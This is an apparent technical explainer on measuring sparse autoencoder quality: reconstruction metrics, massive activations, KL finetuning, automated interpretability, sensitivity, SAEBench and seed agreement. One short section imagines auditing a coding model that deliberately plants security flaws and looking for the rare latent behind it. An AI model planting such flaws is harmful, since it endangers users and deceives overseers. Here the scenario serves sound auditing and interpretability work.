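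Removing the 16% of weights with the smallest magnitudes raised perplexity by 6% and left 39% of latents intact. The damaged latents were largely the same ones. Peak strength was the best single predictor of survival. At 6 bits, 92% of the top quarter of latents by peak strength survived, compared with 5% of the bottom quarter. Frequent latents were again more vulnerable, which gives some independent support to the finding about rarity. But Duan counted only latents that fire on more than one token in 1,000, which excludes over half of the dictionary.

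### The latent an auditor needs

Those very rare latents can be the most important. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a coding model ever plants a security flaw on purpose, and one latent, which fires on one token in 100,000, is active when it does. The figures below are invented, but the arithmetic applies to any latent this rare.

| Latent | Share of tokens | Effect on loss when active | Average effect | 99th percentile |
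|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commas | 5% | 0.02 | 0.001 | 0.02 |
| Planted flaw | 0.001% | 5 | 0.00005 | 0 |

The comma latent is 20 times as important by average effect, although the other latent has 250 times the effect when it fires. The 99th percentile used by Martin-Linares and Ling penalizes rare latents even more, since any latent that is inactive on more than 99% of tokens scores zero, however strong it is when it fires. In their SAEs, about 320 of 65,536 latents are active outside the core on each token, so the average latent fires on only 0.5% of tokens.

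Reconstruction error would not reveal the loss of a latent that fires on about one token in 100,000. If deleting it left 30% of the variance unexplained on the tokens where it fires, the average FVU would rise by 0.000003. Using the highest score instead of the 99th percentile would help only if the sample included a token where the latent fires. A random sample of 100,000 tokens has a 37% chance of including none, which would make the latent look dead.

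A better approach is to score latents on text chosen for the audit. If planted flaws make up 2% of the tokens in that text, the latent that fires on them scores high even at the 99th percentile. The auditor still has to suspect the behaviour and find examples of it, so it is safest to use the short list for everyday work and keep the full dictionary on disk, which takes about 600 MB per layer for Gemma 2 2B.

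## Measuring how well activations are reconstructed

Researchers judge nearly every method described so far partly by how well the SAE reconstructs activations. Some measures compare the reconstruction directly with the original activation. For others, researchers splice the reconstruction into the subject model, meaning they replace the activation with it and run the remaining layers, and then examine the model's predictions. An SAE can do well on one kind of measure and badly on the other.

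### Five measures

| Measure | Definition | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | Average squared distance between activation and reconstruction | How far off is the reconstruction, in the activation's own units? |
| Fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) | Squared error divided by the error of always predicting the mean | What share of the variation between tokens does the SAE miss? |
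| Delta loss | Spliced loss minus original loss | How much worse does the model predict the text? |
| KL divergence | $\sum_y p(y) \log \frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$, for original predictions $p$ and spliced predictions $q$ | How much do the model's predictions change, for better or worse? |
| Loss recovered | Delta loss as a share of the damage from setting the activation to zero, subtracted from 1 | How much better is splicing than deleting the activation? |

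Unlike squared error, FVU can be compared across layers because it removes the scale of the activations. Many papers report its complement, the variance explained. The losses and the KL divergence below are in nats, the unit used with natural logarithms.

Delta loss depends only on the probability of the token that actually comes next, while KL divergence takes into account every possible next token. Suppose the original model gives three candidates probabilities of 50%, 40% and 10%, and the spliced model gives them 50%, 10% and 40%. If the first candidate comes next, the delta loss is zero, but the KL divergence is 0.42. The two are closely related on average. If the original model's probabilities were exactly right, the average delta loss over a long text would equal the average KL divergence, which is never negative.

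Squared error is often a reasonable proxy for damage to the language model's predictions, but only within one training recipe. Gao and colleagues found that delta loss and KL divergence both follow a clean power law in squared error when only the width of the dictionary changes. Changing $k$ after training can break this relationship. At the same squared error, TopK SAEs also damage predictions less than SAEs with other activation functions.

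### The trouble with loss recovered

Suppose the original model has a loss of 2.0, splicing in the SAE raises it to 2.2, and setting the activation to zero raises it to 12.0. The loss recovered is

$$\frac{12.0 - 2.2}{12.0 - 2.0} = 98\%.$$

The score is nearly perfect even though a rise of 0.2 nats increases the model's perplexity by 22%. It is so high because the baseline, zeroing the residual stream, removes everything the model has computed about a token, and almost any reconstruction does better than that. With a baseline loss of 4.0, the same SAE would score 90%.

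OpenAI's 16-million-latent SAE for GPT-4 recovered 98.2% of the loss by this measure. Gao and colleagues preferred to estimate how much pretraining compute a language model would need to match the loss of GPT-4 with the SAE spliced in. They found it would need 10% of the compute used to pretrain GPT-4.

The two figures can both be right because loss falls slowly with compute. If loss were proportional to $C^{-0.05}$, a rise from 2.0 to 2.2 would correspond to a model trained with only 15% of the compute. The compute-equivalent measure is much easier to interpret than loss recovered, but it requires a curve of loss against compute for models of the same family, which outsiders seldom have. It also matches only the average loss, so a spliced GPT-4 won't necessarily make the same mistakes as a smaller model.

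### Massive activations

FVU can also make an SAE look better than it is. In many language models, a few entries of the residual stream become enormous on a few tokens, often the first one in a text. These massive activations help create attention sinks, tokens that receive a large share of the model's attention regardless of their content.

Suppose one entry of the activation vector is 1,000 on 1% of tokens and 0 on the rest. Its variance is $0.01 \times 0.99 \times 1{,}000^2 = 9{,}900$. If all the other entries together have a variance of 100, the total is 10,000. An SAE that reconstructs that entry exactly and predicts the mean for everything else explains 99% of the variance. An SAE that also explains 70% of the other entries' variance scores 99.7%. The first SAE is nearly useless and the second is decent, but their scores differ by only 0.7 percentage points.

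Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, measure the two parts separately. They find the first principal component (PC1), the single direction along which activations vary most, and call everything outside it content. If $w_1$ is PC1's share of the variance, then

$$\text{FVU}_{\text{total}} = w_1\,\text{FVU}_{\text{PC1}} + (1 - w_1)\,\text{FVU}_{\text{content}} .$$

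SAEs reconstruct PC1 almost perfectly, so the first term is nearly zero and content FVU is about $1/(1 - w_1)$ times total FVU. In the middle layers of the ten models Delisle and Tan studied, PC1 accounted for 70% to 99.9% of the variance. In the most extreme case, Qwen-2.5-7B, their SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the content variance unexplained.

They also tested 44 SAEs that other groups had released, and here the problem was much smaller.

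| Collection | SAEs tested | Content FVU divided by total FVU | Example of a large gap (total, content) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Scope | 6 | 1.02 to 1.06 | 0.42, 0.44 |
| OpenAI's SAEs for GPT-2 small | 2 | 1.03 | 0.18, 0.18 |
| Gemma Scope | 24 | 1.04 to 1.56 | 0.25, 0.39 |
| Gemma Scope 2 | 12 | 1.35 to 2.20 | 0.12, 0.27 |

The measures barely differ in the first two collections, and the same is true of Gemma Scope except at one middle layer in each of its two models. This is mainly because of how these groups prepare their data. OpenAI scales activations to a common length, which stops a few long vectors from dominating. For one of its GPT-2 SAEs, the ratio is 1.03 on scaled activations and 10.9 on unscaled ones. The Gemma and Llama collections leave out the markers for the start and end of a text, where many of the massive activations occur. Leaving out the first position cuts PC1's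 share from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, but in Qwen-2.5-7B the share stays at 99.7%.

At a given layer, the ratio is nearly the same for every SAE, so total FVU still ranks them correctly. It is less reliable for comparing layers. For Gemma 2 9B, the layer 9 SAE with 16,384 latents has an L0 of about 114, and a similar SAE at layer 21 has an L0 of about 127. The layer 21 SAE has a lower total FVU (0.18 versus 0.23) but a higher content FVU (0.28 versus 0.24), so which layer appears easier to reconstruct depends on the measure.

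Delisle and Tan tested six Qwen-Scope SAEs separately, because Qwen-Scope's developers had removed unusually long activations from the training data without giving the cutoff. On all tokens, the ratio at the early and middle layers was between 92 and 220, and at layer 7 total FVU was above 1, which is worse than predicting the mean. Leaving out the longest 0.8% of activations brought the ratio down to about 1.03. The SAEs work well on the tokens they were trained for, but anyone who splices them into the model should keep the original activations for the other tokens. A GPT-2 SAE that Delisle and Tan trained on filtered data gave a loss of 5.32 when it reconstructed every token, compared with 4.11 for one trained on unfiltered data.

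There is some evidence that content FVU is a better guide than total FVU to a model's predictions. On Qwen-2.5-7B, Delisle and Tan also tried whitening, which rescales the activations so that all directions have roughly equal variance. Total FVU rose to 2.4 times its previous value, but content FVU fell by 39% and the spliced model's loss fell by 0.04.

Massive activations also distort rankings of latents by importance. Researchers often rank latents by setting each one to zero and measuring how much the model's loss rises. When Delisle and Tan trained SAEs on GPT-2 from different random starting points, 47 of the 50 most important latents had no close match in another run, compared with an expected 27 or so for 50 latents chosen at random. This happens because many different sets of latents can add up to PC1. Each latent points partly along PC1 and partly elsewhere, and the parts that point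 elsewhere cancel. Zeroing one latent breaks the cancellation and raises the loss a lot, even though the latent may not represent anything in particular.

The L1 penalty prevents this because representing PC1 with one well-aligned latent takes smaller coefficients than using many poorly aligned ones. Adding a small L1 penalty to TopK raised the share of top-50 latents that recur between runs from 6% to 95%. In another set of GPT-2 runs, a penalty with the same nominal weight switched off almost every latent, so the weight needs to be chosen carefully.

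Delisle and Tan's remedy is to subtract PC1 before training and add it back to the reconstruction. In the affected models, 73% to 99.5% of the top 50 latents then recur. On Qwen-2.5-7B, content FVU fell by 34% and delta loss fell from 0.115 to 0.065. An ordinary SAE on that model had been using about 63 of its 64 active latents on PC1 whenever a massive activation occurred. On the other models, content FVU improved by only 1% to 5%. For an existing SAE, leaving the latents aligned with PC1 out of the ranking is enough and requires no retraining.

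### Where FVU and delta loss come apart

Even without massive activations, FVU doesn't measure whether an error matters to the model. Squared error weights all directions equally, but later layers respond strongly to some directions and hardly at all to others. The same amount of error can therefore damage the model's performance at one site but not at another.

*Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* reports that SAEs for the instruction-tuned Qwen3-1.7B explain a substantial share of the variance at nearly every layer and site, but that delta loss varies much more. SAEs on the residual stream and the MLP outputs preserve the model's predictions well in the first two layers, do markedly worse in layers 2 to 4, and then gradually improve with depth. Variance explained gives little indication of the poor results in layers 2 to 4. SAEs on the attention outputs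 degrade the model's predictions most overall.

In Qwen3-4B the two measures even rank the sites differently. SAEs on the MLP outputs of the middle layers explain notably less variance than SAEs on the attention outputs, but splicing them in harms the model's predictions less. The measures also differ when L0 changes. Averaged over the layers of Qwen3-1.7B, doubling the target L0 from 80 to 160 hardly changes the variance explained but generally improves the predictions, so FVU alone gives little reason to allow the extra latents.

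The paper suggests, but doesn't test, that attention outputs are harder to reconstruct because they encode relations between tokens, and that layers 2 to 4 are a transitional stage. Google DeepMind found a different pattern in Gemma Scope 2, where FVU is about the same at all three sites but delta loss is consistently highest for the residual stream. The higher delta loss is expected, because replacing the residual stream replaces everything the model has computed for a token so far, while replacing an MLP or attention output changes only one contribution to it. The attention sites aren't identical, however, because Google DeepMind's SAEs reconstruct the outputs of the attention heads before the attention layer's final matrix, while the Qwen3 SAEs reconstruct the output after it.

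The Qwen3 evaluation also used the same kind of web text as the training, so its results may not hold for conversations, which these chat models are meant for.

### Finetuning on the model's predictions

An SAE can be trained directly to preserve the subject model's predictions. In end-to-end training, the subject model runs with the SAE's reconstruction in place of the original activations, and the loss includes the KL divergence between its output and the original output. Gradients flow back through the later layers into the SAE, so training gives more weight to errors that change the predictions.

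End-to-end training takes a lot of compute because every step runs the whole subject model and then backpropagates through its later layers. Ordinary training can use stored activations, which only require running the model up to the chosen layer. Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, argues that a short finetune is enough. Karvonen trained SAEs on 500 million tokens, applying the KL term only to the last 25 million (5%), and compared this with full end-to-end training at four values of $k$ on Gemma 2 2B, using 65,000 latents, and at one value on Pythia-160M.

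Google DeepMind finetuned a few of the Gemma Scope 2 SAEs in this way. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{\text{MSE} + \alpha\beta\,\text{KL}}{1 + \beta}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{\text{MSE}}{\text{KL} + 10^{-8}} ,$$

where MSE is the squared error and $\beta$ sets the relative weight of the KL term. Training treats $\alpha$ as a constant when it computes gradients. If the squared error is 0.2 and the KL divergence is 0.05, then $\alpha$ is 4 and both terms contribute equally at $\beta = 1$. The total stays at 0.2, the same as the squared error alone, so the same settings work across layers, widths and sparsity levels.

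The method improves agreement with the original model's predictions, sometimes by a wide margin. In *ScopeSAE*, Zeng, Fu and colleagues (2026) finetuned an SAE on 20 million tokens with a KL term and cut its KL divergence by 80%. They froze the encoder and changed only the decoder columns, so every latent fired exactly as before on a given activation. A much lower KL divergence therefore doesn't show that the latents detect anything more meaningful.

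### Reconstructions that beat the original

Before that finetuning, splicing in the same SAE's reconstructions had unexpectedly made the model's loss lower than with the original activations. Zeng and colleagues call this "reconstruction better than original."

Their method, ScopeSAE, picks a different layer for each token, as RouteSAE does, but by a different rule. It works as follows:

1. Run the model on a text. For each token and each candidate layer $l$, compute the score $s_l = h_l \cdot \nabla_{h_l} \log p(y)$, where $h_l$ is the residual stream and $y$ is the true next token. This is a first-order estimate of how much the log-probability of $y$ would fall if $h_l$ were zero.
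2. Choose the layer with the highest score.
3. Standardise the activation from that layer and reconstruct it with a TopK SAE shared by all the layers.
4. Undo the standardisation, put the result back at the same layer, and let the model finish.

Zeng and colleagues standardise the scores across layers before choosing, to stop layers with large gradients from always being chosen. This step has no effect, because subtracting the same number from all of a token's scores and dividing them all by another doesn't change which score is largest.

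They trained an SAE with 16,384 latents on layers 3 to 11 of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, using 100 million tokens. With 64 active latents, the results were:

| SAE | Delta loss | KL divergence | Normalised squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScopeSAE | −0.20 | 495 | 0.24 |
| TopK at layer 11 | +0.10 | 109 | 0.13 |
| RouteSAE | +0.11 | 83 | 0.17 |
| ScopeSAE after KL finetuning | +0.07 | 98 | – |

The KL figures appear to be totals for texts of 512 tokens, which would put ScopeSAE at about 0.97 nats per token and TopK at 0.21. RouteSAE is close to a single-layer SAE here, because its router selected layer 3 for 99.4% of tokens. Delta loss was also negative on three other Llama and Qwen models, ranging from −0.12 on Llama-3.1-8B to −1.15 on Qwen2.5-0.5B.

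Zeng and colleagues explain the result as a kind of noise removal. They argue that training on the activations that matter most for prediction leads the SAE to keep what helps the prediction and drop what doesn't. They split each activation into a part along the gradient of the log-probability and a part perpendicular to it. In the typical reconstruction, the part along the gradient was 1.28 times as large as in the original, while the perpendicular part was only 0.87 times as large. Adding the missing perpendicular part back raised the loss by 0.33. The effect disappeared after KL finetuning, which they take as further evidence. But that finetuning pulls the output towards the original model's, so it would remove any difference between the two, whatever the cause.

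Replacing activations with a lossy reconstruction can improve the model's predictions only if the original predictions have a flaw that the SAE corrects, or if the procedure brings in information about later text. If the model's probabilities were exactly right given the text so far, no change based on that text alone could lower its average loss.

The layer choice could easily carry such information, because it depends on the true next token. Choosing among nine layers can convey up to $\log 9 \approx 2.2$ nats, eleven times the improvement. To test this, Zeng and colleagues retrained the SAE, choosing the layer according to the model's top guess instead of the true token. Delta loss was −0.206, practically unchanged. They also applied the original rule to separate SAEs trained at each layer. Delta loss was +0.081, so choosing the layer this way isn't enough by itself to produce the improvement.

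These good controls suggest that using the true next token as the target contributes little, but they may not rule out a leak altogether. Zeng and colleagues compute the scores with a single backward pass. For a whole text, such a pass normally gives the gradient of the summed log-probabilities of all its tokens, so a token's scores would also depend on the model's later predictions, which have the true next token as input. Using the model's own predicted tokens as targets doesn't remove that dependence. A cleaner test would choose each token's layer from a copy of the text that stops at that token.

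Another of their experiments suggests that the choice of layer for each token matters a great deal. They took the three highest-scoring layers for each token and chose among them using averages over many batches. The SAE still found slightly more interpretable latents than before, but delta loss rose from −0.197 to −0.005. A leak could explain this, but so could the right layer differing from token to token.

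The original predictions may have been flawed only in being underconfident. With the original rule, loss fell by 0.44 on tokens where the model's top guess was already right and rose by 0.14 where it was wrong, as happens when predictions become sharper. ScopeSAE trains on activations selected for pushing towards a particular token, so its reconstructions may push harder in that direction. One could test this by sharpening the original model's output by a fixed amount and seeing how much of the 0.20 remains. The model also seems to have had plenty of room to improve, since its original loss works out at about 3.98, roughly what Delisle and Tan measured for the much weaker GPT-2 small, though on different text.

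Although ScopeSAE gives the lower loss, its KL divergence is more than four times that of the TopK SAE, so the spliced model behaves less like the original. Whatever its cause, the lower loss doesn't make the reconstruction better, because an SAE used to understand a model must preserve the model's mistakes as well as its successes.

### A perfect score with nothing learned

Perfect scores also don't guarantee that a dictionary's codes are easy to understand, even when the metrics are measured correctly. Gao and colleagues describe the limiting case of an infinitely wide SAE with $k = 1$. Its FVU, delta loss and KL divergence would all be zero and its loss recovered would be 100%, but its code would be no easier to understand than the activation itself.

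Such a dictionary would be too large to build. For activations spread evenly in all directions of a $d$-dimensional space, reaching an FVU of 0.1 with one active latent takes roughly $10^{d/2}$ latents, or $10^{1152}$ for the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B. Real dictionaries are far smaller, but widening one or splitting its latents moves it toward this extreme and improves all five measures.

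## Measuring whether latents can be understood

Researchers use other tests to check whether people can understand an SAE's latents, but "interpretable" can mean several things. Take a dictionary with a latent explained as "harmful requests". Someone who calls it interpretable could be making any of these claims:

- The explanation fits the texts where the latent fires. They all contain harmful requests.
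- The latent fires wherever the explanation applies. It doesn't skip some harmful requests.
- The latent does one thing downstream. For example, it makes the model refuse and has few unrelated effects.
- The dictionary covers the concepts that matter. If the model represents something an auditor would want to know about, some latent stands for it.

The most common test, automated interpretability, mainly checks whether the explanation fits the texts where the latent fires.

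### Automated interpretability

No one can read enough text to explain millions of latents, so researchers have language models do it:

1. Run the subject model and the SAE on a large body of text and record where the latent fires.
2. Show some of these texts to a language model, the explainer, and ask for a short explanation of what activates the latent.
3. Give the explanation to a second language model, the scorer, along with new texts. The latent fires on only some of them, and the scorer predicts which.
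4. Compare the predictions with the latent's actual activations. The better they match, the higher the score.

Ghilardi and colleagues, for instance, used Gemini 2.0 Flash as both explainer and scorer. They recorded activations over 10 million tokens. For each latent, they gave the explainer 20 texts of 32 tokens, half of them chosen at random.

The scorer's task varies. In simulation, it predicts how strongly the latent fires, for example on a scale from 0 to 10. In detection, it predicts only whether a text activates the latent. In fuzzing, it sees texts with some words marked and judges whether the marked words fit the explanation. In an example from *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024), the explanation is "football positions, specifically the tight end". The scorer should accept a sentence about a player with "tight end" marked and reject a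 sentence about coaches with "about" and "men" marked. According to *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026), choices in the pipeline account for most of the variance in scores, so scores from different papers are hard to compare.

### "Don't stop" explained as "stop"

An explanation can score well even if it is much too broad. Gao and colleagues describe a feature that fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The explanation "stop" gets a high score under an earlier OpenAI method, although the feature does not fire on most uses of the word.

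Recall and precision distinguish these cases. An explanation's recall is the share of the latent's firings that it predicts, and its precision is the share of its predicted firings that actually happen. Suppose a latent fires only on "stop" after "don't" or "can't", and 50 of the 1,000 occurrences of "stop" in a text follow one of those words. The explanation "stop" then has a recall of 100% and a precision of 5%.

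If we test this explanation on 100 texts where the latent fires and 100 random texts of 32 tokens each, only about three of the random texts will contain "stop", so the scorer will get about 197 of the 200 right, or 98.5%. The correct explanation would get 100%, and a difference that small is easy to miss. If every text in the second group contained "stop" without "don't" or "can't", the scorer would get only half right, no better than guessing. Gao and colleagues expect the problem to get worse in larger dictionaries because the latents in them are more specific.

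### Explanations made of token patterns

Measuring precision properly requires running the scorer on a lot of text where the latent might fire, which was too expensive with GPT-4. Gao and colleagues instead used an improved version of Neuron to Graph (N2G), a much cheaper method that explains latents with short token patterns rather than English sentences. N2G cuts an activating text down to the shortest ending that still activates the latent at half strength or more. It then replaces the remaining tokens with padding one at a time, and any token that makes no difference becomes a wildcard. For the "don't stop" latent, the pattern would keep "don't".

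The patterns work well for some latents and badly for others. One latent's explanation had a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.56, while another's had 0.06 and 0.05. N2G can't express anything more abstract than a token pattern, so a latent with a low score may still be meaningful. On GPT-2 small, the explanations' recall was over 1.5 times as high for TopK SAEs as for ReLU SAEs, with only slightly lower precision.

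Gao and colleagues also measured how much of the model these explanations account for. They replaced each latent's activations with the values its explanation predicts, decoded the result and inserted it into GPT-2. This test penalises explanations both for missing activations and for predicting ones that don't occur, according to how much each error affects the model's predictions. The explanations captured more than simple statistics of token pairs, and larger, sparser dictionaries did better.

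### What a latent does downstream

A latent with a good explanation could still affect the model's output in many unrelated ways. To measure this, Gao and colleagues set one active latent at a time to zero and recorded the change in the model's score for every possible next token, at that position and later ones. After subtracting the median change at each position, they put all the changes into one list $\delta$ of length $N$ and computed

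$$\frac{1}{N}\,\frac{\big(\sum_j |\delta_j|\big)^2}{\sum_j \delta_j^2} .$$

If a latent changes only $m$ of the $N$ scores, all by the same amount, the result is $m/N$. For changes drawn from a normal distribution, it is about 64%. Latents in GPT-2 SAEs had values of 10% to 14%, compared with 60% for single entries of the residual stream. Effects became sparser as $k$ increased, but this trend reversed at $k = 512$, which is close to the 768 dimensions of the residual stream.

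Latents are thus much more selective than single entries, but 10% is still about 80,000 scores, since GPT-2 has about 50,000 possible tokens and the test covered 16 positions. Sparsity also doesn't measure whether a latent has a single effect. A latent that makes the model switch to French would change the scores of a large part of the vocabulary, while one that promotes five unrelated words would look very sparse.

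### Feature sensitivity

When a latent fails to fire on a text that fits its explanation, either the latent or the explanation could be at fault. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) avoids this ambiguity by measuring sensitivity without an explanation. It collects 15 short texts that activate a latent and uses GPT-4.1-mini to write ten more like them. The latent's sensitivity is the share of the new texts that activate it.

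They tested SAEs from the first Gemma Scope collection on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Average sensitivity was between 0.92 and 0.94 for dictionaries with about 65,000 latents, but only 0.85 to 0.87 for those with a million. Sensitivity also fell with width in all seven kinds of SAE they tested at smaller sizes, including Matryoshka SAEs. At a given width, sensitivity was higher when more latents were active.

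To check whether the generated texts were poor imitations, Tian and colleagues asked people to compare texts with a latent's activating examples without knowing where each text came from. The raters found 79% of the generated texts that had failed to activate the latent indistinguishable from the examples, compared with 83% of texts that did activate it. Some of these latents may respond to a real distinction that neither the raters nor GPT-4.1-mini noticed. But anyone who labels a latent by reading its examples will miss the distinction too, and will expect the latent to activate where it doesn't.

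The averages leave out many latents. Tian and colleagues excluded latents that fired too rarely to provide 15 examples in 2 million tokens, or that often stopped firing when the text was shortened. This removed 51% of the latents they sampled at a width of 65,000 and 79% at a width of a million. They report that the decline with width remains after controlling for how often latents fire, but the average for the widest SAEs covers only about a fifth of the latents sampled.

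### Why wider SAEs can still score well

Google DeepMind found that width has no significant effect on automated interpretability scores in Gemma Scope 2. This is consistent with the fall in sensitivity, because the scoring almost never includes texts that should activate a latent but don't.

Suppose one text in 10,000 mentions watermelons, and a watermelon latent fires on half of these. All the activating texts in the test mention watermelons, so the explanation fits them all. The latent misses only one text in 20,000, so a sample of 100 random texts has only about a 0.5% chance of including one it misses. The latent will therefore almost always get the same score as one that fires on every text that mentions watermelons.

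Individual latents show the same gap. Tian and colleagues tested 2,061 latents from a Gemma Scope SAE with a million latents, and 1,347 had an automated interpretability score of at least 0.9. Of these 1,347, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, including 23 at 0.2 or less. Across all the latents tested, the two measures correlated at only 0.24.

Widening the dictionary may slightly raise the automated score. At the same L0, a wider dictionary has rarer latents on average, and Google DeepMind found that rarer latents tend to score a little better. The two studies also used different subject models and SAEs, so their figures might not match exactly even if they measured the same thing.

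### SAEBench

*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) combines eight measures into a standard suite, because no single measure covers everything users want from an SAE.

| Measure | Test | A good score suggests that |
|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered | Splice in the reconstruction | The model still predicts text well |
| Automated interpretability | Have a language model predict which texts activate a latent | Explanations fit the latents |
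| Sparse probing | Train a classifier for a labelled concept on only 1, 2 or 5 latents | A few latents capture the concept |
| Absorption | Look for words where a first-letter latent fails to fire and others make up for it | General latents have few gaps |
| RAVEL | Copy some latent values from "Tokyo" to "Paris", so that the model places Paris in Japan but still expects French there | Different attributes have different latents |
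| Unlearning | Force latents for a topic to negative values whenever they fire | Knowledge can be removed without harming the rest |
| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Train a classifier that confuses profession with gender, then switch off the gender latents | A few latents contain the whole unwanted concept |
| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Switch off the latents for one class and check the classifiers for all classes | Different classes have different latents |

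Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 SAEs with seven methods on Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-160M, with widths from about 4,000 to 65,000. Their main finding is that better reconstruction doesn't reliably improve results on the practical tests. On Gemma 2 2B with an L0 below 100, BatchTopK had the best reconstructions and Matryoshka SAEs came fifth of seven. But Matryoshka SAEs generally did best on absorption, RAVEL, sparse probing, SCR and TPP at the L0 values most people use. At an L0 above 200, they often no longer did best. Plain ReLU SAEs, which reconstructed activations worst, did best at detecting a concept with a single latent when L0 was above 200.

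The best dictionary width also depends on the measure. As dictionaries grew from 4,000 to 65,000 latents, scores for loss recovered and automated interpretability generally improved, while absorption got worse and SCR fell for most methods. Matryoshka SAEs were the exception, with only slightly more absorption and generally better SCR.

No single L0 is best for all eight measures either. Low values often make latents easier to understand, while scores on RAVEL and TPP are best at values above 400. Karvonen and colleagues suggest 50 to 150 as a compromise. They advise against combining the measures into one score because any weighting would be arbitrary.

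### Board games

Researchers could judge a dictionary more easily if they knew which features the subject model has. They come close to knowing this for models trained on board games. In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) used small transformers that had learned chess or Othello from lists of moves alone. These models keep track of the board internally, so a good SAE should have latents for facts such as "there is a knight on f3".

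They scored the SAEs on coverage and board reconstruction. Both use F1, which combines precision and recall and equals 1 for a perfect classifier. Here the latent is used to predict the fact, whereas an explanation is used to predict the latent, so precision and recall are swapped. Coverage finds the latent with the highest F1 for each fact and averages those scores over all facts. Board reconstruction finds all the latents that are right about a fact at least 95% of the time they fire. It then predicts that the fact is true whenever any of them fires, and scores the resulting board.

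| Trained on the activations of a | Chess: coverage | Chess: reconstruction | Othello: coverage | Othello: reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained model | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Model with random weights | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |

The latents of the best SAEs together capture most of the board, but single latents are poor detectors of single facts. This would make sense if several latents share a fact and each fires on only some of the positions where that fact holds. A latent that is always right when it fires, but fires on only 30% of the relevant positions, has an F1 of 0.46. Anyone who read only its activating examples would think it was a perfect detector. Linear probes trained on the same activations score at least 0.98 on every measure, so the information is present in the model.

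SAEs with 8,192 latents did better on the board measures than SAEs with 4,096, although the two sizes looked equally good by L0 and loss recovered. But the board measures only cover facts that researchers chose, so a latent for a useful idea they hadn't thought of would not raise the score.

### Synthetic data

Synthetic activations remove this problem because researchers know every feature that went into them. *SynthSAEBench* generates activations with 768 entries from 16,384 features, some of which are correlated or can occur only when a more general feature is present. The SAEs have 4,096 latents, on the assumption that real dictionaries are also too small for all of a model's features.

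Matryoshka SAEs were the best detectors of the true features, with an F1 of about 0.88. Classifiers trained directly on the 4,096 most common features averaged 0.974. All the features here are directions, as SAEs assume, so the shortfall can't come from activations that violate that assumption. Raising L0 increased recall and lowered precision, which fits Tian and colleagues' finding that sensitivity rises with L0.

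An SAE can reconstruct its input well without finding the true features. Matching Pursuit SAEs, which choose latents one at a time and subtract each one's contribution before choosing the next, gave the best reconstructions of any method tested but recovered the true features poorly. As the features overlapped more, these SAEs explained more variance while their F1 scores fell, so they were using the overlap to improve reconstruction instead of finding the features. An ordinary SAE's simple encoder is less able to do this.

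### Testing the benchmark itself

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* uses the same synthetic data to test SAEBench, and two of the benchmark's measures, SCR and TPP, do badly. A perfect SAE, built directly from the 4,096 most common true features, scored lower on SCR than 11 of 35 trained SAEs. When the test switched off 50 or more latents, SCR tended to be lower for SAEs that had recovered the features better. TPP at its standard setting barely correlated with how well an SAE's directions matched the true ones. On Gemma 2 2B, both scores fell during training when the tests switched off 500 latents.

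The scores also vary when researchers rerun a test on the same SAE with a different random seed. For a Gemma Scope SAE with 65,000 latents, the table gives the smallest difference between two single runs that is unlikely to be noise.

| Measure | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing on 113 datasets, one latent | 0.763 | 0.004 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.016 |
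| SCR, 10 latents | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| TPP, 50 latents | 0.094 | 0.083 |

The 113-dataset version of sparse probing, which SAEBench added after publication, was the most reliable measure overall, but it did not separate similar SAEs well. When four Matryoshka variants were each trained from three random seeds, a different variant scored best for each seed on many of the other measures. A small gain on SAEBench from a single training run is therefore weak evidence that a new method is better.

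Two of the five measures that favoured Matryoshka SAEs are SCR and TPP, so the original case for these SAEs is weaker than it looked. The general finding still seems sound, because *SynthSAEBench*, which relies on neither measure, also finds that Matryoshka SAEs recover features best despite mediocre reconstruction.

### Agreement between random seeds

If SAEs found the subject model's true features, two SAEs trained on the same data from different random starting values should learn the same latents. Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. They paired the latents of two SAEs once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction, each time making the paired directions as similar as possible overall. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7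 in each.

SAEs with 32,768 latents trained on an MLP in Pythia-160M shared only 42% of their latents. SAEs with 131,072 latents trained on Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Wider dictionaries and higher values of $k$ reduced the overlap, while longer training increased it. ReLU and gated SAEs trained with an L1 penalty had more overlap than TopK SAEs.

Shared latents had better explanations on average, but some unshared latents also scored highly, such as one for abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations. Training more SAEs finds more such latents, but slowly. With nine SAEs for Pythia-160M, about 35% of the latents in each still had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

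Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found more agreement between SAEs in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents on GPT-2 and compared only decoder directions. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs. Most latents reappeared in nearly every run, and a smaller group reappeared in almost none. Removing stable latents damaged reconstruction and next-token predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. Stable latents also had better explanations, which more often described phrases than fragments of words.

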